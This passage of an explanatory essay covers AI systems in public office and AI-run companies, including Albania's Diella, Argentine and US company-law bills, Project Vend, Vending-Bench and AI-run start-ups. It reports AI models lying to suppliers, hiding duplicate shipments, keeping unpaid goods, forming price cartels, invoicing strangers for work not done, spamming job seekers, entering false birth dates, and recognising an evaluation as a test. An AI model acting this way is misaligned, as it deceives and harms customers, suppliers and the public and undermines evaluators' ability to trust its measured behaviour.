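| Member of the UK House of Commons | 18 | British, Irish or qualifying Commonwealth | No |
| Member of the US House of Representatives | 25 | American for at least seven years | No, but must live in the state |
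| Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming | 18 | American | Yes |

An AI fails all of these tests, but a human who intends to obey an AI passes them as easily as anyone else, because none of the rules concerns how an office-holder will make decisions.

Ministers do not always have to be elected, and in September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would oversee public contracts. Tirana Times (2025) reported that he promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". But the German broadcaster DW reported that Diella was not on the list of 16 cabinet members, and that the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". So Diella is a government software project under the prime minister's responsibility, with no vote in the cabinet.

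The Albanian constitution seems to bar an AI from serving as a minister. Vox News' *What happens to responsibility when power has no human face?*, which reprints DW's reporting, interprets Article 100 as requiring every cabinet member to be a natural person, and quotes the lawyer Sokol Hazizaj's view that an AI minister "has no basis in the Constitution". Article 103 seems a firmer basis for excluding an AI, since it opens ministerial office to anyone eligible for parliament, and only citizens are eligible. According to the Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister*, the opposition instead objected to the direct responsibility that the decree gave to Rama.

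An article in European Western Balkans (2025) raises a similar concern, arguing that patronage could continue behind an appearance of neutrality because the government controls Diella's data and no independent body can inspect the system. The people who write the tender criteria can still be bribed. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up in court* reports corruption investigations into people who created the system. These investigations do not prove that anyone rigged a tender through Diella, but they undercut the claim that replacing a minister with software removes corruptible people from the process.

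In 2026, Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the AI minister Diella uses, asked the Administrative Court to suspend their use and claimed €1 million in moral damages. According to DW, the filing names the cabinet, the national information agency, the private company that helped produce the avatar, and Rama, but not Diella, which could not be named as a defendant.

### A politician who promises to obey an AI

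Miller's plan would have made the mayor's office human-fronted, as a company can be. Whether a democracy should tolerate that depends partly on the free mandate, the principle that elected representatives may vote as they see fit. Germany's constitution binds members of the Bundestag only to their conscience, not to orders or instructions. The French constitution voids any binding mandate. British courts would not enforce an MP's promise to vote a certain way.

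Supporters of an AI proxy can appeal to this principle too. If representatives may decide as they like, they may choose to follow a program, just as many now follow their party's whips on subjects they know little about. The voters in Cheyenne knew what Miller was offering, whereas voters usually know less about the donors and advisers behind a candidate. Because the promise isn't binding, the human can break it if the AI proposes something monstrous, and voters can remove the human either way. A ban would also need someone to enforce it, and an official with the power to disqualify candidates for how they intend to make decisions could use it on a candidate who promises to follow a party, a church or a weekly poll of constituents.

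Opponents argue that the law protects representatives from instructions so that they will use their own judgment, and that a representative who promises not to use it defeats that purpose. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them judgment as well as industry. The comparison with whips also makes the AI look more accountable than it is. Whips have to bargain with members who may rebel, and their party faces the voters at the next election, while the company behind a chatbot never faces them. OpenAI ended VIC's campaign by enforcing its terms of use. If Miller had already won, the same decision would have taken away the AI whose judgment Cheyenne had voted for, and an unannounced update to the model could have changed that judgment without anyone in the city noticing.

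It also matters how many officials follow the same model. One councillor who follows a chatbot has only one vote, but a hundred legislators who follow the same model would be a bloc that no voter had chosen and that could vote together without meeting.

The argument from freedom is strongest for legislators, because courts generally do not ask why a member of parliament voted yes. But when mayors and ministers use powers that a statute gives to them personally, English courts can quash a decision if the official simply took somebody else's orders. In 1970 the High Court quashed a planning decision in *Lavender* because the housing minister had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. A minister who signed whatever an AI recommended would seem open to the same challenge. That gives people affected by a decision a remedy, but only after the election and one decision at a time.

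Voters would also have to know that a politician uses AI. Endacott and Miller advertised their AI systems, and voters turned them down. An office-holder can rely on one privately without breaking any eligibility rule or giving voters a chance to object. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often consulted AI tools for a second opinion. He was criticized for it, but the public learned of this only because he mentioned it.

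## Which governments are opening company law to AI-run firms, and which are closing it?

Argentina's government has sent the Senate a bill that would let companies operate without employees and leave management decisions to AI. Delaware's plan for an "artificial intelligence company" is similar. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, and legislators in other states have introduced bills to do the same. The Argentine bill hardly conflicts with these three laws, because it would not make any AI a person and they do not stop an AI from running a company.

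### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains that Argentina's 1972 company law does not allow a company without persons, meaning either human beings or legal persons that human beings represent. An AI could already run an Argentine company if the owner approved all its decisions, but someone would still have to hold the shares.

On 29 May 2026 the government of President Javier Milei sent Congress a bill to replace Argentina's General Companies Law. Most of it concerns ordinary businesses. Founders could set up a company with an electronic signature, the company could pursue any lawful activity, and a single shareholder could own a company of any type, according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval. The bill also introduces the "automated company", which would do its business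 through algorithms or AI agents. It would need no employees but would have to include the word "Automated" in its name. Another new company type is for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members hold digital tokens and whose rules run as code on a blockchain.

Milei called the idea the "non-human corporation" in an early June Financial Times article to which the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, contributed. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* describes a strategy that combines these corporations with unregulated AI and competitive taxes. AI agents or robots would operate such a corporation, which could have human shareholders but would not need them.

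The draft relies on humans more than the article suggests. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that even the DAO, the most autonomous form in the bill, needs a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature. It also needs a human promoter, who has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Article 260 also reserves the DAO's management body for humans, whose names go on the public register.

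The promoter, who signs the founding document and handles the set-up, has unlimited liability for obligations from that period, but outsiders can no longer pursue the promoter for them once the company is properly registered. This liability therefore protects the first suppliers and hardly anyone else. Suppose the kitchenware company were an Argentine DAO. If the promoter ordered a container of pans before registration and the company never paid, the promoter would owe the whole price. If one of the pans burned a customer a year later, the customer could claim only against the company's assets, unless a human administrator had acted deliberately, abused their powers or broken the law.

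It is also unclear whether a DAO could have no owners. Stanciuc reads the bill as allowing a company without shareholders. But the DAO chapter requires the code to restrict ownership to identified members, so a DAO with no members would fit the chapter badly.

The automated company raises a different difficulty, because the human-only rule is in the DAO chapter and an automated company is an ordinary company that has handed work to software. Petra Cremaschi, in *La Inteligencia Artificial aplicada al órgano de administración de sociedades*, sees new questions about directors' duty of diligence once the law lets companies use AI in their management. A director sued over a bad decision could reply that the law allowed the company to leave it to the AI, and the shareholders could answer that the director should have checked. A court would have to decide how much checking is enough. If very little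 is enough, the law would in effect allow directors to be nominees.

### The case for the bill and the case against it

Sturzenegger defended the bill before the Senate's General Legislation Committee on 24 June. Senators and others had reservations about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs, according to *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026). The bill then stalled until the governing bloc revived it on 11 August, according to *Senado* (Ybarra, 2026) in La Nación.

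Supporters mainly want to attract investment. Diario Panorama's opinion article *La sociedad automatizada es lo que Argentina necesita* (2026) presents the automated company as a way to fit the law to new business models and attract digital businesses to register in Argentina. A better argument for the bill is that registration can help the people who deal with these firms. Some businesses that run on code already operate without a legal form, whereas a registered company has a name, an address and assets that a court can seize. A supplier can also learn from the label "Automated" that AI runs the firm, which the records of a human-fronted company would hide. This argument works only if AI-run firms choose the label. A founder who expects customers or banks to distrust it can register an ordinary company, appoint a compliant director and never mention the AI.

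Some opponents object to the principle. In an article summarised in ECIJA's *Milei’s proposal for companies without human staff* (2026), Mauricio París calls full legal personality for entities without consciousness, morality or the capacity to suffer "a surrender of the law to technology". As stated, this argument would also rule out legal personality for a railway company, which has none of those qualities either. The objection makes more sense as a version of LoPucki's, that a company without people is no longer restrained by their scruples and their fear of prison.

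Others ask who is liable when an AI-run company causes harm. Grispo (2026), in *¿Quién responde si una empresa manejada por IA causa un daño?*, treats this as the main question in the debate, and it was the one that eventually swayed the government.

A third group of critics, from civil society, attacks the bill as part of a package. *El Senado de remate* (2026), a joint document published by the Argentine environmental foundation FARN, is mostly about a separate property bill, which it describes as a covert repeal of the country's rural land law. It covers the companies bill under the heading "the vehicle that erases the trail", apparently out of concern that land buyers could hide behind companies. They could do that without AI, but a company run by software, with optional shareholders, would be a convenient way to hide.

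The provinces have a separate complaint because they keep the company registers, and the bill would forbid registries and enforcement authorities to issue resolutions that restrict its provisions or attach conditions to them. A provincial registrar could not, for example, require every automated company to file the name of whoever controls its software. In *Resolución Nº 14*, the Senado de Corrientes, a provincial upper house, asked the province's national senators to take provincial autonomy into account when they deal with the bill.

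### The August change

On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, told the committee that the bloc would change the rules on automated companies. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas* (2026) reported this as a retreat from companies without human participation. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), the change would require a natural or legal person to be responsible for how the company operates.

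Bullrich described the bloc's position in two different ways. She said it wanted "responsables físicos", which in Spanish legal language means natural persons. But according to El Día, she also said the management body should include at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems. The difference matters because a legal person can be a company. Nobody had published a final text at that point.

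Suppose the Argentine kitchenware company names a second company as its responsible person. If the second company is an established auditing firm with staff, insurance and a reputation, an injured customer may be better off than with a human nominee who has no savings. If it is another automated company with almost nothing in the bank, the customer could sue it but would collect almost nothing, and the same AI could be running both companies. This resembles Bayern's pair of American LLCs that own each other. The Argentine bill would make such a chain easy to build because, as Marval notes, single-member companies could hold stakes in other single-member companies.

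So letting a legal person fill the role reopens part of the gap. The Senate could close it by requiring the responsible company to have human directors and enough capital or insurance to pay claims. The competence requirement might also help if an official could reject an unsuitable company, but it is hard to see which official could do so when registries are forbidden to add conditions.

The bill was still in committee when El Día reported the change on 20 August, and more hearings were due in the following weeks. There is no clear sign that the Senate had voted on it by early December 2026.

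### A stricter Argentine draft

A separate bill in Argentina's lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would set stricter rules for automated companies. It would give them full legal personality and limited liability, but each would need a named human resident of the country as its compliance officer. That person would answer for the lawful operation of the system and for the company's obligations to tax authorities, workers and consumers.

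If the post stays vacant for more than 30 days, the company loses limited liability for debts that arise during the vacancy, and the administrators and shareholders who tolerated the vacancy become personally liable for them. Once the company fills the post, limited liability returns for later debts only. This sanction is cleverer than the American 90-day rule for LLCs without members, because the company carries on and those responsible have a reason to act quickly. But it fails for an automated company with no human administrators or shareholders, because nobody would be liable for the debts.

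Other articles of the bill partly cover ownerless entities. They define the beneficial owner as a human who holds more than 10 percent of the capital or votes, or who has effective control by any means. Low-risk companies would be registered automatically if the registry did not respond within 24 working hours, unless they had failed to identify their beneficial owners. An ownerless entity would therefore at least need an official to approve its registration. Automated companies above a certain size or risk would also have to buy insurance against harm their systems cause, and every automated company would have to keep records from which a court could reconstruct important automated decisions.

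The compliance officer could still be a nominee. The bill even helps a careless nominee, because the officer of a company that enters its AI systems in a voluntary register is presumed diligent unless the injured party proves otherwise. Compulsory insurance seems the more valuable protection, because it pays the customer whether or not anyone at the company was diligent.

### American laws against AI personhood

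Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded a similar list from its legal definition of "person" in 2023. Utah's 2024 law bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, bodies of water, plants, the weather and astronomical objects.

Those lists show that legislators were thinking largely about nature when they included AI in these laws. Campaigners have won legal personhood for rivers in several countries, and some in Utah wanted the same for the shrinking Great Salt Lake. That focus helps explain why none of the laws deals with the ways an AI can control a company.

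Idaho's law stops anyone from granting personhood to an AI. North Dakota's definition excludes AI wherever its statutes use the word "person", so an AI could not be a member of an LLC there in its own name. But the definition includes organisations such as companies, so it still covers an LLC that has promised to follow an AI's decisions.

All three states have also based their LLC statutes on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, the model law on which Bayern built the memberless LLC. Refusing personhood to AI does not weaken Bayern's argument there, because the argument depends on the company being a legal person, not the AI. It would be a bold reading for a Utah judge to rule that upholding such a company amounts to recognising the AI behind it as a person. It would also be awkward in Utah, which passed a law in 2023 giving DAOs, organisations that run on code, legal status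 as companies. The legislature passed that law and the one refusing personhood to AI about a year apart, and the two are consistent.

Oklahoma's HB 3546, a 2026 bill, has a similar but explicit limit. It denies personhood to AI and preserves the position of existing companies. Such a clause is almost unavoidable, since no legislature wants to cast doubt on thousands of ordinary businesses that use software. The clause would also protect human-fronted entities.

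Ohio's HB 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them personhood. It would also bar them from marrying, owning property, or serving as officers, directors or managers of a company. Missouri legislators have introduced a similar bill.

The Ohio bill's ban on AIs holding corporate office would have little effect on boards, since company law usually requires human directors anyway, but it could affect managers more. In LLC law a manager is someone with formal power to run the company, while in everyday English the word describes Luna's job at Andon Market. If Ohio courts used the everyday meaning, the bill would forbid an AI to run a shop even for an attentive human owner. If they used the formal meaning, the owner could remove the AI's title and let it keep running the shop, and the ban would not cover human-fronted entities,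 where the AI holds no title.

The ban on property has the same weakness. It would stop a legislature or court from treating an AI as the owner of a bank account, but human-fronted and ownerless companies own their accounts themselves.

| Text | Human-fronted entity | Ownerless entity | AI as a legal person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho, North Dakota and Utah laws | Untouched | Untouched on the likeliest reading | Refused |
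| Oklahoma HB 3546 | Untouched | Probably untouched | Refused |
| Ohio HB 469 | Caught only if the AI counts as a "manager" | Caught only if the AI counts as a "manager" | Refused, with no right to own property |
| Argentine government bill, as sent | Allowed | Possibly allowed for automated companies; a DAO needs human administrators | Not created |
| Argentine government bill, with the August change | Allowed | Possible only with a responsible person, perhaps another company | Not created |
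| Argentine lower-house bill | Allowed, with a resident human answerable | Hard to register | Not created |

None of these texts interferes with a human-run firm that uses AI as a tool, except perhaps the Ohio bill on its widest reading.

### Is refusing personhood worth the trouble?

Claggett argues for the Ohio bill on the grounds that a human should always be liable for what an AI does, and that the law should settle this before the technology outpaces it. Claggett also wants the bill's marriage ban to keep software from gaining the authority a spouse can have over someone's money and medical care.

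Critics can fairly say that these laws forbid something nobody has done. The Ohio bill also rules on whether AI is sentient, a question scientists and philosophers have not settled. That ruling is unnecessary, because a legislature can refuse personhood to an AI whether or not the AI feels anything. Supporters can reasonably answer that a ban is easiest to pass while no AI-run business has money to spend against it. But a later legislature that wanted the registration fees could easily repeal it.

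European lawmakers reached a similar position after first leaning towards legal status for robots. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, partly because the status could let manufacturers escape liability. In 2020 Parliament called for AI liability rules based on the premise that AI systems have no legal personality. Neither resolution was binding, but the second focused on who pays for damage, as the Argentine debate eventually did.

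A state would also have trouble keeping AI-run companies out, because its courts would generally defer to the law of a company's home state. Just as a memberless Virginia LLC could trade in California, a Delaware artificial intelligence company could probably do business in Ohio even if Ohio passed its bill. Ohio could try to apply its ban to every company doing business there, but it would then have to defend that in court. Argentina's automated companies would raise the same issue between countries. An Idaho court could let one sue a local supplier without contradicting the state's ban on AI personhood, because the claimant would be a foreign company.

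## How well do AI systems run businesses so far?

AI systems can now run a vending machine at a profit, at least when the customers are already in the building. They do much worse when they have to find customers. In 2026, a shop, a café and more than twenty online ventures run by AI systems all lost money, even as scores on a simulated vending business kept rising.

### Project Vend

In 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic had an AI run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The AI, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. People from Andon Labs restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, played the wholesaler.

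Claudius lost money, and Anthropic wrote afterwards that it would not hire Claudius to run the shop. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from selling tungsten cubes, which had become a craze among the staff, for less than Claudius had paid for them. Employees also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. When one employee questioned offering a staff discount when 99 percent of the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

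It also invented facts. For a time it asked customers to pay into an account it had made up. At the end of March it reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another firm to restock the shelves. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later 4.5, ran vending machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The newer models probably helped, but Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to tools and procedures. Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, could now see what it had paid for each item and take payment before ordering, and it had to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

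An AI manager named Seymour Cash helped much less. It cut discounts by about 80 percent but tripled refunds, and it approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. The manager ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. An AI supervisor may therefore be a poor check on an AI-run company unless it runs on a different model.

The shop had some unusual advantages. Its customers were colleagues who had begun to tire of pressing it for discounts, and a human had to complete every purchase because Claudius had no way to pay. The sums were also small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with a little over $14,000 in total sales.

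Claudius and Cash were still easy to fool. They were ready to lock in a January price for 400 pounds of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system. The reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

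### Vending-Bench

Office shops are slow to run and hard to repeat, so Andon Labs compares models in a simulation called Vending-Bench. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an AI starts with $500 and one vending machine in San Francisco and has a simulated year to make money. It looks for wholesalers, bargains with them by email, orders stock, moves it from storage to the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the AI fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

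When this version came out in November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with about $5,500. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515 by September 2026. In November 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported $16,484 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

The best score has been rising by about $820 a month. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. At the present rate, the best model would need nearly five more years to reach that amount, though an ordinary shopkeeper might earn far less.

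Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, with $9,628, although it is one of the two top models on Epoch AI's index of general ability. It recognised the test and remembered details from the published paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a set-up, and it took customers' complaints for exam questions. It also placed orders too small for wholesale discounts and paid about 40 percent more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks that reluctance to take risks explains only part of the poor result. Because the model suspected a test, its score is a doubtful guide to how it would run a real shop.

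The simulation also makes the task easier by supplying the customers. Sales depend on the price, the weekday, the season and the weather, and an AI that stocks popular goods at sensible prices will sell them.

### Shops and start-ups in 2026

AI-run businesses can struggle to attract real customers. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, managed by an AI called Mona, makes fewer than ten sales on most days (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*). On many days, the fees for running the AI match or exceed the café's takings. Andon Market in San Francisco seems to have the same trouble. According to Slashdot's summary, a reporter from the news site SFGate visited in September and found no customers and a shop that was losing money fast.

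The AIs at these businesses handle some management tasks well. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. It was worse at purchasing. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, relays that the café's AI, Mona, ordered 120 eggs though the café had no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

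These losses do not show that a human manager would have done better, because new cafés often lose money and Andon Labs had no human-run café for comparison.

An AI can do more of the work itself in an online business because the business needs no premises. Two labs have tried giving AI agents cash, a computer and an instruction to make money. Bottleneck Labs, which tests agents on real tasks, began with an existing phone app (*GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*) and then let seven models each start a business from nothing (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). Andon Labs followed with fifteen businesses, five for each of three models. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists each business's result, and Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) explains the rules.

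| Test | Models | Length | Cash at start | New revenue | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One phone app, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 hours | $350 | $0 | $447 |
| Seven businesses, September 2026 | Seven leading models | 72 hours | $300 each | $0 | Almost $3,200, of which about $2,800 was computing |
| Fifteen businesses, December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | 77 hours | $1,000 each | $826 | $2,742, without the cost of computing |

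In the first test, the agent made some sound changes to the app's code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers, and the app went from 61 users to 66. In the second, almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time, one for more than forty hours in a row. The dismissal at Andon Market showed a similar passivity. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) presents it as an example of how AI agents struggle to act without prompting.

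GPT-6.2 Astra came first in the December test by doing almost nothing, with no sales and an average loss of $89 per business. Claude Fable 5.2 made eleven of the twelve sales, mostly energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes, but spent so much on advertising that it lost $203 per business. A three-day profit ranking favours whichever model spends least, so Fable's second place is the more encouraging result.

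Every sale came through Google ads. About 1.7 percent of people who clicked on Fable's ads bought something, compared with roughly 4 percent for a typical human-run business. If Fable had matched the human rate and the extra orders had cost nothing to fill, it would have earned about $940 more and come within $100 of breaking even across its five businesses, not counting computing costs. That is a fairly small gap for businesses that were three days old. Andon Labs concluded that AI models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close, which seems fair for very small businesses.

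### AI agents with their own money

The agents in these tests could spend money but did not own it, because an AI cannot own property. The money belonged to a lab or to a company that held the account. Bottleneck Labs gave its first agent a current account from Meow, which advertises an LLC for every agent, and Andon Labs gave each of its businesses a bank account and a debit card.

The AI best known for its wealth is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, connected to an X account in 2024. That July the American investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October a stranger created a cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus, based on a crude joke from the chatbot's posts, and the account promoted it. Within weeks all the coins together were worth more than $1 billion at market prices, and those that people had sent to Truth Terminal's wallet were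 worth more than $1 million. Those in the wallet legally belonged to Ayrey or to whatever organisation he used to hold them.

Nearly all of this wealth came from human attention, since Truth Terminal had no product. One rich admirer made a gift, and speculators bought a coin because other people were talking about the chatbot. Such a fortune is hard to spend, because selling a large holding drives the price down, and hard to repeat once the novelty has gone. But Mona's café and the online start-ups lack attention more than anything else, so an AI that can hold an audience may get rich sooner than one that can manage a shop.

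### Lies and cartels

Claudius failed by being too obliging, which Anthropic suspects came from training the model to be helpful. In 2026, the worrying behaviour has mostly been ruthlessness instead. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. By that standard, all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for.

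It is less clear that lying raises earnings overall. The false soda price worked, but Opus 5.5 earned the least of the three, and GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, earned more than all three.

In a competitive version of the test, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 began to coordinate prices once they learned they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games, whereas its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. A developer can apparently change this behaviour from one release to the next, though Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. A cartel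 among AI-run firms with thousands of outlets could take a great deal of money from customers without any human ordering it.

The simulation may exaggerate the problem, because its instructions tell the AI that only the final bank balance counts, and the simulated world has no police or competition authority. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) offers another explanation, that training can reward bad behaviour while models avoid thinking of themselves as bad, so they find excuses for what they do.

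Misconduct has also involved real people. In the September test by Bottleneck Labs, the model Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. The lab cancelled the invoices at once. Behavior differed between models in December, when Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and Fable 5.2 refused to give a false one.

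### From a shop to a large firm

The largest budget in these experiments is the $100,000 that Andon Labs gave Luna. Nobody has published a test in which an AI ran a large firm, with departments, long projects and rivals that respond to its moves. Researchers have instead tested whether AI agents can do the jobs inside a company.

In December 2024, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm with internal websites and simulated colleagues. It tests AI agents on 175 tasks in areas such as programming, project management, finance and personnel. The best agent completed 24 percent of them at first, and a newer model completed about 30 percent in 2025.

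Epoch AI has since run a harder test, using real work from its own office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This result is not comparable with the earlier one, because a model can finish a task and still fall short of what an employer would accept. But the two results suggest that a company staffed only by AI would currently produce a lot of work that someone would have to redo.

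An AI that took over an established firm would not have to find its first customers, which most of the start-ups failed to do. Skyfall AI plans to buy a business for its AI to run, which would therefore be a more informative experiment than opening another new shop.

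## Would AI-managed firms outcompete firms run by people?

AI-managed firms would probably outcompete human-run firms first in businesses where mistakes cost little or other people bear the losses. The AI-run shops and start-ups of 2026 lost money, so for now the question is about future AI managers that are as competent as ordinary human ones. By then, human-run firms would be using the same AI as a tool, so an AI-run firm could save only the pay of the people who still make decisions and the time they take.

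### Why firms exist

Markets could in principle do everything that companies do. The kitchenware company might hire a packer for each parcel and a photographer for each bowl, at that day's price. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, explained that people set up companies because markets are costly to use. Someone has to find out the prices and, as Eli Dourado's *The Nature of the Firm* notes, negotiate contracts that plan for every contingency. Economists call these transaction costs. An employer avoids many of them by hiring the packer once and then giving orders. Giving orders has its own costs, because the bosses of a growing firm lose track of what is going on. A firm therefore grows until doing one more task inside would cost as much as buying it outside.

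According to *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), Oliver Williamson argued that contracts are most open to exploitation when people cannot foresee everything, some will cheat when they can, and some investments are worth little outside one relationship. If a pottery spends $50,000 on moulds for a kitchenware company's bowls, the company can then demand a lower price, because nobody else wants the moulds. A pottery that expects this won't buy them. The two businesses can avoid the problem by merging.

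Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart explained why ownership of assets such as moulds affects who is willing to invest. No contract covers every situation, and the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open.

Firms have a further cost when their managers are not their owners, which Michael Jensen and William Meckling called agency cost in 1976. Xu and Farrell (2015), in *Theory of the Firm*, divide it into what owners spend on monitoring, what managers spend to prove they can be trusted ("bonding"), and the loss that remains. Fama and Jensen (1983) proposed that organisations control this cost by having some people propose and carry out decisions while others approve and monitor them, a division that a human-fronted entity keeps only formally.

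### What an AI manager changes

Good managers are scarce, and each can run only so much. In his early 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes what might happen if firms could copy them. At Google, copies of an AI version of the chief executive would replace the company's 30,000 middle managers. They would review code, answer customers and negotiate, all following the same plan. The firm could also copy a whole team that had worked well together and put it on a thousand projects, which human companies can't do. Patel cites the writer Gwern Branwen, who thinks the best companies fail to take over every industry because they consist of people and cannot replicate themselves.

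Patel is only "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work, and the essay assumes AI that can do basically anything a human can. But firms could benefit from copying AI managers even if the AI were less capable. If an AI can run one online shop well, a copy can run a second for only the cost of computing, whereas a human-run chain has to find another manager.

Copies can also share what they learn. A chief executive sees reports that subordinates have filtered, while a central AI could in principle take in every customer conversation. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that people pass on knowledge slowly, while AI systems can do it almost instantly. This faster sharing weakens one of the main limits on the size of firms. AI also has an advantage in bargaining, because it can negotiate with many suppliers at once and keep going for months.

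One possible advantage of AI-managed firms is less shirking. Hadfield and Koh observe that most people dislike work, but designers can ostensibly build an AI that doesn't and therefore needs no supervision. Experiments so far are less encouraging, since most agents in the September start-up test sat idle for much of it. Hadfield and Koh explain that designers may not get the behavior they want because they cannot specify every goal in training, just as lawyers cannot write a complete contract, so the agency problem persists in a different form.

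Scholars disagree about how easily owners could see this problem. In *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*, Crane (2024) argues that an AI's goals would be explicit, because someone has to write them down, but its reasoning would be opaque. He contrasts this with human managers, whose motives are hidden but whose actions are clear. Hadfield and Koh think the goals of current systems are opaque as well, and the evidence favours their view. Owners can read the instruction they gave an AI, but not what training added to it. In Andon Labs' vending simulation, models with the same instruction differed in whether they lied to suppliers.

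Patel accepts that shareholders would find it harder to monitor the firm, even as it ran more smoothly inside, because the AI managers would know everything about the business and shareholders roughly nothing. Employees would also wonder whom the AI serves. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) lists the worker, the boss, the company and the AI's developer as candidates. In an ownerless entity, nobody outside can lose money to a disloyal manager, so nobody has a financial reason to correct one.

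Copying an AI manager also carries a risk, because copies tend to make the same mistake. Suppose a chain has 1,000 shops and each human manager has a 2 percent chance of badly misjudging the Christmas order. In a typical year, about 20 shops have a bad Christmas. If one AI places all the orders from the same information, the average is still 20, but every shop could have a bad Christmas together one year in 50. Few firms would survive that year. The effect could be larger across an economy. Hadfield and Koh give the example of the 2010 "Flash Crash", which trading algorithms probably made worse. It wiped about $1 trillion off share prices in 15 minutes, though prices soon recovered most of the loss.

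Grossman and Hart's question of who controls a firm's assets also applies to its AI manager. Most AI-run firms would rent their AI from a developer, which could raise the price, change the model or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the chatbot that was running for mayor in Cheyenne. The developer would control the firm's most important asset. The firm could instead use a model with downloadable weights, though that model would be somewhat weaker.

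### Larger firms or smaller ones

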